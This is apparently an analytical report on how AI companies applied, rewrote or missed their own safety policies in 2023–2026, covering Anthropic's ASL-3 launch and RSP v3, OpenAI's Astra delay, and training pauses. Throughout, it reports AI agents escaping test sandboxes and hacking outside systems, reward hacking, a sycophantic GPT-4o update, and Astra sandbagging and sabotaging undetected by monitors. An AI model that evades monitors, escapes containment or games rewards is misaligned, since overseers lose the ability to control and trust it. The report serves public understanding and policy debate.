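OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's.

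### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025, the company released all its models under ASL-2, the basic level. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of model weights by criminals and other non-government attackers. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

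On 22 May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having established that the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold, though that model had improved at proxy tasks for weapons work. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of those tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried.

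#### Why the tests could not settle the question

Making a biological weapon is a long process in which many steps can fail, so a model that answers exam questions well may still be little help to a would-be attacker. Anthropic (2026) later described the problem as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

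How a policy treats uncertainty matters as much as where it sets the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had to strengthen safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if it had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. As described, this rule required Anthropic to add the safeguards or hold back Opus 4 once it could not rule out the danger. The same page presents ASL-3 for Opus 4 as a precaution that the policy allowed, which suggests that Anthropic had more choice than the rule gave it.

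#### What Anthropic added

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. To build them, Anthropic categorized possible uses as prohibited, legitimate but related to weapons, or clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each category and trained language models to tell them apart. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

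Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because someone building a weapon would need repeated help over a long period. It was less concerned about single, publicly available facts, such as the formula of the nerve agent sarin. Slower but more accurate monitors checked conversations afterwards, and outside researchers could earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks. When staff learned of a new jailbreak, they generated many variations of it and retrained the classifiers, aiming to finish within days or weeks. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions.

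Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a requirement that two people authorise access. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its most secure systems. Model weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives staff more time to notice and stop a theft.

The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Anthropic later called the overall cost reasonable.

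#### Did the policy make the difference?

There is good evidence that Anthropic's policy changed the conditions of Opus 4's release, but no public document shows that ASL-3 delayed the launch. In October 2024, seven months before the launch, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 safeguards that included real-time classifiers, monitoring after the fact, access controls and a rapid response to jailbreaks. By starting early, the company could add the safeguards without an obvious delay.

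Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Claude Opus 4. Sonnet 4 showed smaller improvements on the weapons tests, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2. The company, date, market and law were the same for both models, so the test results explain why only Opus 4 got the stronger safeguards, while a general wish to appear careful does not.

In February 2026 Anthropic described its policy as an "internal forcing function" that had made safeguards a condition of launching models and so encouraged staff to build them faster. The 2024 plan is consistent with this account. But Anthropic was assessing its own policy, in an announcement that also justified rewriting it, and nobody knows how quickly a company with the same staff and no policy would have built the classifiers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that OpenAI set out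 similar steps in June 2025, when its models approached its own High threshold for biology. OpenAI also had a written framework, so its behaviour doesn't show how much of this work was due to frameworks and how much to growing concern about biology across the industry. Law is an unlikely explanation, because the AI-specific laws took effect later.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI had more to lose from a delay in 2026, because Astra was a commercial flagship and the Critical threshold applied to its development as well as its release. A model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

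| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was at Critical | OpenAI was pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | It had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | The largest planned run and much other Astra work were still on hold |
| 1 September | Astra was at Critical, with safeguards good enough for release | The large run had restarted on 28 August; some small experiments were still on hold |
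| 3 September | It released the model as GPT-6 Astra | |

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, and published it the next day. It spent the following weeks gathering better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can attack known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious and recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on this test, Astra found two more flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

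Experts then tested Astra on well-protected software. When a browser opened a file that Astra had prepared, the attack escaped the browser's defences and ran commands on the computer. In a separate test, Astra combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. After these results, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

#### What the framework required

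The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at Critical until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules and continued the rest. It gave safety research priority when moving paused work into more secure systems.

Whether this complied with the framework depends on how one reads its instruction to halt. The instruction applies once a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI made that finding only on 1 September, after the large run had resumed. The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" the necessary safeguards, which is easier than building them. If the security measures of 7 August counted as that specification, the company could have ended a complete halt almost as soon as it began. Another passage requires safeguards during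 development for models that OpenAI only expects to reach Critical, and pausing work that wasn't secure enough fits that passage well.

OpenAI was partly writing the standard while it was deciding whether Astra met it. The framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical, and OpenAI had written that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that on 18 August the company was still planning a revision to cover the new safeguards. OpenAI probably kept within the framework's text, but the text was loose enough to permit anything from a long halt to almost none.

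#### What the threshold changed

Part of the slowdown had started before OpenAI knew that Astra might be at Critical. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the incident forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's September account also links the two-week pause to the incident. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

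The monitoring rules help separate the effect of the break-in from that of the threshold. After the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model used tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship. On 7 August it extended the requirement to all tool use, but only for Astra. The break-in explains the general rule, while the extension for Astra was very probably due to the threshold.

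By the time of release OpenAI had added several safeguards:

- stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model, and network controls so that a single failure would not open a path to the internet;
- encryption of saved copies of the model;
- an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as intended, that Astra had to pass before staff could use it;
- monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions, with staff expected to stop an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false;
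- similar monitors for customers' use of Astra, which can stop a task automatically;
- training to refuse harmful hacking requests, with tighter limits for accounts that OpenAI considers risky;
- access to the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers at first, and later for more people working on defence.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

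Some of the safeguard test results were encouraging. In one set of attempts to trick the model into helping with prohibited hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never attempted one.

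OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a weakness in monitoring, one of the main safeguards for Astra. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI pointed out that this happened mainly when testers had asked for it, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the company released its most dangerous model with a monitoring system that worked less well than it had on the previous model.

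OpenAI stated that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the government of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not published an earlier launch date. OpenAI took 27 days from the first announcement to reach a decision and release the model, but some of that time would have passed even without a delay.

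### Pauses after incidents

Anthropic also paused some work in the summer of 2026, after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during tests. Its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that it paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. For several weeks it stopped reinforcement learning in the training environments (the simulated tasks and settings in which a model learns) that it considered riskier. During that break it built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but Anthropic was keeping some environments closed until staff had reviewed them.

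The company had already slowed down twice that year without announcing it at the time. In February it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training because the model had learned to earn rewards without doing the assigned work properly. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month because it was creating new ones faster than it could check them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments and repaired those before using them again. They had also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its intentions.

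Anthropic did not disclose these decisions for months, so a desire for publicity does not explain them well. It also did not need a threshold or an official order to make them. They look like ordinary quality control, except that a faulty training environment can produce a model that cheats or deceives. Anthropic later tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 faulty environments. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its restrictions and attack other systems to get a better score, to a greater degree than the company's normal models.

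OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first. OpenAI had meant to give an agent in a training run only a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September the agent found a gap in the filter for internet addresses, reached the public internet and used a chatbot there. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company first stopped that run, then decided to pause all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the second pause in three months.

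OpenAI resumed the work on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. Since then it has run its most advanced training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

This pause worked differently from the one the Preparedness Framework prescribes. OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the training was safe enough. The argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. When the first assumption failed, OpenAI could no longer rely on the argument, so it paused. A single observable fact can invalidate a safety case, whereas a capability threshold requires staff to measure how dangerous a model is, which is often difficult, as the biology tests showed. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear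 power.

### Could law explain these pauses?

By the time of the Astra delay, legal duties had become a plausible explanation for holding back a release. California's transparency act was in force, and the European Commission had gained its power to fine providers five days before OpenAI's first announcement about Astra. When a company's voluntary policy overlaps with its legal duties, the company has a reason to follow that policy even if its managers have lost enthusiasm for it.

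New rules also seemed likely. Axios reported that US officials had briefed companies that same week on a planned process for testing models before release, but had not said how long a review would take. Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI therefore had a reason to act first, and it was open about wanting a role in writing the rules. OpenAI called for urgent government action in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* and promised its own proposals for pacing development.

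The timing nevertheless suggests that the incidents were the main cause of the training pauses. OpenAI restricted its models' use of code and internet tools immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, and stopped the affected run in September as soon as its agent had escaped. It did not wait for a legal deadline in either case. Anthropic had a different framework, and its main safety policy set no threshold for hacking. It still paused similar work within weeks of OpenAI, after much the same kind of accident, and gave similar reasons.

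Law may have had more influence on how much the companies disclosed and how they described it. Other audiences may have influenced this too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, noted that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars. Investors may welcome evidence that a company can control its products, but they also dislike delays. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter on 28 July asking the US government to help build a way to slow development, and some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. The letter probably encouraged the pauses, but Altman was already describing a pause in training by 30 July.

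Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that these pauses were a good first step but too improvised. He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify and that covered all the leading developers. None of the summer pauses met that description. The companies chose what to stop, decided when it was safe to restart, and in most cases told the public afterwards.

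### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 is different because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. The company paused the general release of new frontier models. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

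No written threshold required any of this. In February, Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitment to pause, and in April it added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it was still free to pause. The delay was therefore a decision by the company's leaders, as with GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. The 14-day wait is closer to a written policy because it applies to every new frontier model, but it is an experiment that Anthropic can end at any time.

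Pending law is a stronger explanation here than it was in August. Alongside these steps, Amodei proposed legislation that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a short trial of the same idea and gives the company some experience with a rule it may later have to follow.

The delay probably gave everyone else little extra time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible when one company delays one stage of its work while its smaller experiments and its competitors continue. The estimate depends on a model of future AI progress and could be well off. It also does not measure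 whether the six weeks will make Anthropic's next model safer, which was the reason the company gave for the delay.

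## When companies rewrote or missed their own rules

Nine months before it delayed its next model, Anthropic removed from its safety policy the commitment to pause when safeguards were not ready. It could do so because a voluntary rule binds a company only until the company changes it. A company gives up almost nothing when it promises strong safeguards for a future model. The promise becomes hard to keep when a nearly finished model approaches the threshold and the safeguards are late.

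By then the company has also learned more about the rule's flaws, so changing the rule does not prove bad faith. A better test is whether the old wording would have stopped or delayed a release that then went ahead.

Companies have departed from their own rules in four main ways:

- an open revision, in which the company announces the new text and explains what it has removed;
- a quiet revision, in which it changes the text but does not draw attention to the removal;
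- a reinterpretation, in which it keeps the words but reads them so that the duty does not apply, as critics accused OpenAI of doing in 2026 over the safeguards for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex;
- a missed duty, in which it does what the rule requires late, badly or not at all.

Missing a rule can lead a company to rewrite it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its own three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it openly extended the deadline to six months because rushing made the tests worse. No release is known to have changed because of the lapses or the new deadline.

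### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force until February 2026, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and the company could not supply them at once, it could first use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. Anthropic would take harsher steps only if those failed. It would then withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights, and pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected to need these steps rarely.

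A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

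Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, trace how this clause broadened. The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, a competitor with weaker safeguards could be enough to justify one. The pause commitment was therefore conditional well before Anthropic dropped it, although few people outside the company seem to have read the footnote that way.

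#### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
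|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Show the same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by governments |
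| Sabotage important work, because people rely on it and give it wide access | Describe the model's abilities, monitoring and risk in public reports | Show that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Complete ambitious security projects, monitor all critical development work and publish the findings | Show that neither governments, nor malicious employees, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

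The two columns differ most in the last row. There, Anthropic plans projects and reports for itself, but it recommends a strong argument that the model is safe, even from misuse by a company's own chief executive. The old policy was closer to the recommendation. It required a written case that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level and, at the highest research threshold, security against theft by governments.

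Two conditional promises to delay remain in an appendix. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own safeguards are weaker. Neither promise covers what is probably the most likely situation, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless.

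Anthropic added two kinds of public document. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment, and the company grades its own progress towards them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from all its public models and from some that only staff use. Anthropic must disclose in them when a model poses significant risk, even if its own contribution is relatively small compared with that of competitors' models. If that comparison is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only when the public report on a highly capable model leaves out important information.

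Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added provisions on pausing and outside review. The other changes mainly redefined thresholds and reporting duties, most recently in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

#### Why Anthropic changed it

The company's main reason was that competitors might not match its restraint. If one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind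 had recently expressed similar doubts that any one company could slow down without regulation.

Anthropic also argued that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. It had hoped that a model crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it was too uncertain about its biology tests to make a strong case. Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it said that one company might be unable to build the safeguards expected at higher levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable governments was not yet achievable. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

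Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one reason for it was the enormous pressure inside Anthropic to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities. Crossing the next threshold would have forced the company to pause or slow down. He did not think staff had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure. He expected risk assessments to be more honest once a bad result no longer had such drastic consequences.

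That is a real problem with severe penalties, and Karnofsky's account is credible partly because it is unflattering. But it doesn't show that the penalty had to be removed. The pressure arose because the company that would have to pause also measured the model, and an outside assessor could also have relieved that pressure. Karnofsky responds that outside review was still experimental, and that reviewers with enough expertise and no ties to Anthropic were hard to find.

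#### Arguments for and against

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worried most that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Because a pause would have been costly, it would have been a credible sign that the company believed its own warnings. A report justifying a release despite high risk would attract much less attention. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

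They added that, by Anthropic's own logic, a company that considers regulation the only solution should campaign harder for it. They suggested promises that Anthropic could have kept regardless of what its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability. Under version 3.0, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and usually decides what to leave out of its reports.

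In the policy's favour, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better ones when it could do so at similar cost. The Risk Reports also cover internal models, which can be dangerous before public release. Williams and Freund found the argument from honesty most persuasive. If Anthropic could not provide the required safeguards, it could pause and fall behind, or use the escape clause, which would give it an incentive to play down its contribution to the risk. They preferred a third option, in which Anthropic admitted in advance that it would probably not pause.

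Others agreed that the old rule was unworkable but still thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had publicly rebuked a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger replied that he had been describing the conditions in the text, not promising that the text would stay the same.

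Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, praised Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to break the rule, but argued that people had relied on the promise and that the company had benefited from their trust. He quotes another employee, Drake Thomas, who supported the rewrite but conceded that the early text and many staff statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement. As Karnofsky pointed out, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but that does little to warn people when staff describe the policy as binding.

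#### Did a release change?

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect. The old policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it was becoming harder to show that its models could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It later concluded that Mythos Preview could not double the pace of AI progress, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any previous model. A strict reading of the old policy might have required security that the company did not have.

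Karnofsky, however, had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025, and Thomas recalled that drafts similar to the final policy had been widely visible to staff for at least three months, so it was not a last-minute response to this model. Karnofsky also wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. The company therefore changed the rule before it clearly applied, but was aware of the burden it could impose.

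The only known change is to the policy's text. Neither version had a formal threshold for hacking, the danger that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The old policy listed hacking as a danger to investigate and mentioned phased releases as a possible response. Version 3.0 removed hacking from the policy six weeks before the restriction.

Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe such a policy would make any leading company pause or slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's partial halt of work on Astra in August comes closest to a counterexample, but the company's framework was only one of the causes, and it is debatable whether the delay was significant.

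### What a competitor's release permits

The competitor clause that OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 is narrower than Anthropic's old one. It applies only after a competitor's release and requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's clause had no such condition on safeguards, and Anthropic could have used it when a competitor was only about to reach a threshold.

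Both companies wanted to avoid putting a careful developer at a disadvantage without making the public any safer. But such clauses could allow every company to lower its safeguards towards those of the least careful one. If one developer released a model with almost no protection against misuse, a second could weaken its own protection to a little above that level, and a third could cite both to justify doing the same. OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI would judge that itself, and it can see a competitor's safeguards only from outside.

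OpenAI answered such worries with a promise to announce any adjustment. It has announced none, so unless it has broken that promise, the clause has so far changed only the company's written rules.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy began with demanding safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not follow. Version 3.0 begins with more modest safeguards, and Anthropic will adopt the stronger set if others do or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could in theory produce the same safeguards, but people who want stronger ones now have to show that the conditions for them exist, whereas before, people who wanted weaker ones had to argue for an exception.

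### Two edits before Claude Opus 4

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, its next level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. It needed that definition to start building the safeguards early. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it had still not defined the ASL-4 safeguards. It wrote in its policy at the time that it planned to add the definition in a future update.

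When asked about the promise, a company spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. That was true, but the policy did not contain the safeguards or the detailed warning tests that the company had originally promised.

Anthropic had dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of the policy. It recorded the removal in the policy's change log, explaining that thresholds do not fall naturally into neat levels. On its website, Anthropic described version 2.1 as a set of minor updates and mentioned the replacement commitment, but not the removal. A careful reader could have found the change, but most people could easily have missed it.

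The 2023 wording would have required Anthropic to finish defining ASL-4 before launching Opus 4, so keeping that wording might have delayed the launch. The length of the delay is hard to estimate, because Anthropic later concluded that it could not usefully list safeguards so far ahead. A finished definition would not have changed Opus 4's safeguards, because Anthropic had found that the model did not need ASL-4.

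A smaller edit was more closely connected with the launch. On 14 May 2025, eight days before Opus 4 went on sale, Anthropic changed its rules so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that handle model weights. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a government.

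Anthropic argued in the policy's change log that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft of the weights, which few employees could steal anyway. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in March, when it last revised the policy. Karnofsky later wrote that staff had disagreed about what the standard required, and that stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time they had. If the stricter interpretation was correct, Anthropic could not have met its own standard on launch day and would have needed substitute measures or more time. Anthropic announced the edit, which of all the changes to its policy is the most likely to have affected a launch date.

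### Bans on military use

Other rules restrict who may use a model and for what, so rewriting them can open a model to new customers without a new launch. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" applications. The company then replaced them with a shorter version that still banned using its services to develop or use weapons but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the rules clearer. The Intercept reported the omission on 12 January.

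OpenAI replied that it had wanted broad principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency to protect open-source software. The old wording had left it unclear whether such projects were allowed. This is a sensible reason to add an exception for defensive work, but OpenAI removed the whole ban and publicly explained the change only after a journalist asked.

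Military access to OpenAI's technology grew after the policy edit. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril to improve systems that shoot down drones, and in June 2025 it won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. A plain reading of the old ban would have ruled out both. The edit was probably not the only cause of these deals, because OpenAI was already working with the Pentagon when it explained the change. It seems to have decided that it wanted military customers and then changed the policy to allow them.

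Google made a similar change a year later. After a staff protest in 2018, it had listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed the list from its AI Principles. The new version calls instead for human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

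Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the new principles in a blog post. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security. They explained the new approach without directly telling readers that the weapons pledge was gone, so the change falls somewhere between an open and a quiet revision.

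The effect on access is less clear than at OpenAI. In December 2025 the Defense Department made Google's Gemini available to its staff through a new AI platform, initially for tasks such as research and drafting documents. The platform is weak evidence that removing the old pledge mattered, because the pledge had not banned all military work and Google had continued to sell cloud computing to the armed forces while the pledge was in force. The removal clearly did allow Google to accept weapons work later without breaking a published promise.

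### Late safety documents

A company can also publish a model's safety information late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to all users of its free app within days. It did not publish a model card (its name for a system card) until 16 April, 22 days after the release. The first version was six pages long, and outside experts complained that it contained too little about the model's risks.

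Google had promised such reports in the White House commitments of July 2023. Those commitments did not cover models that fell short of the industry frontier, but Google could hardly argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did, since it had advertised the model as its most intelligent and the leader of a popular ranking. Google instead said that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish the model card when the model became generally available.

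With that explanation, Google reinterpreted "public release". Users may expect faults in a model labeled experimental, but the label does not limit how many people can misuse it, and anyone with a Google account could use this one. Google delayed the documents but not the model's launch. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking separate international safety commitments that it had signed in 2024. Google answered that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

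Anthropic faced a similar charge in April 2026. Version 3.0 required it to publish an analysis whenever it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Some partners in Project Glasswing had been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic published its analysis on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began.

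*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a LessWrong post, argues that the company probably missed the first duty. Anthropic cited the rule on public deployment to explain why it was publishing the analysis in April, although only selected organisations had access to the model. According to the post, if limited access counted as public deployment on 7 April, it should also have counted when the first partners received the model. One reader disagreed, saying that public deployment normally means that members of the public can use a model, and that the passage in the system card might have been left over from an earlier draft.

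The post describes the 30-day duty as unclear. Anthropic had rated one kind of risk from the model as very low but higher than for earlier models, and "significant" could refer to the increase or to the total. The 30 days also start only when the company makes its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for that. A company could in theory use a model internally for months before the 30 days began.

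Anthropic is not known to have replied to the charge. If it had met an earlier deadline, the public would have learned sooner about the risks of a system that large technology companies were already using, and the model would not necessarily have been delayed. In May, Anthropic reworded both duties in version 3.3, but it still did not define public deployment or set a deadline for deciding whether an internal model posed significant new risks. The same dispute could therefore arise over its next model.

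## Staff protest, safety team departures and whistleblowing

Employees are usually the first to know that a company is about to break its own rules, and often nobody else finds out. They can argue inside the company, refuse to do the work, protest together, resign, found a competitor or tell outsiders. Companies have reason to listen, because few people can train the most capable models and competitors are eager to hire them. Even so, employees have seldom stopped a particular release.

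### Arguing inside the company

The *New York Times* reported that in March 2023 two Google employees who reviewed AI products recommended against launching the chatbot Bard because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, the reviewers' director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their assessment and played down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the assessment. Google launched Bard that month, but told the newspaper it had released the chatbot as a limited experiment because of these debates. If so, the reviewers influenced how Google presented Bard and how many people could use it at first.

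OpenAI has admitted that it overruled some of its own testers when it released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025. The testers had told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because automated tests and a trial with users had gone well. The new version flattered people and encouraged them in bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, called the launch a mistake, and promised that testers' impressions could block future launches even without measurements to support them.

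Basu recounts a September 2026 *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.
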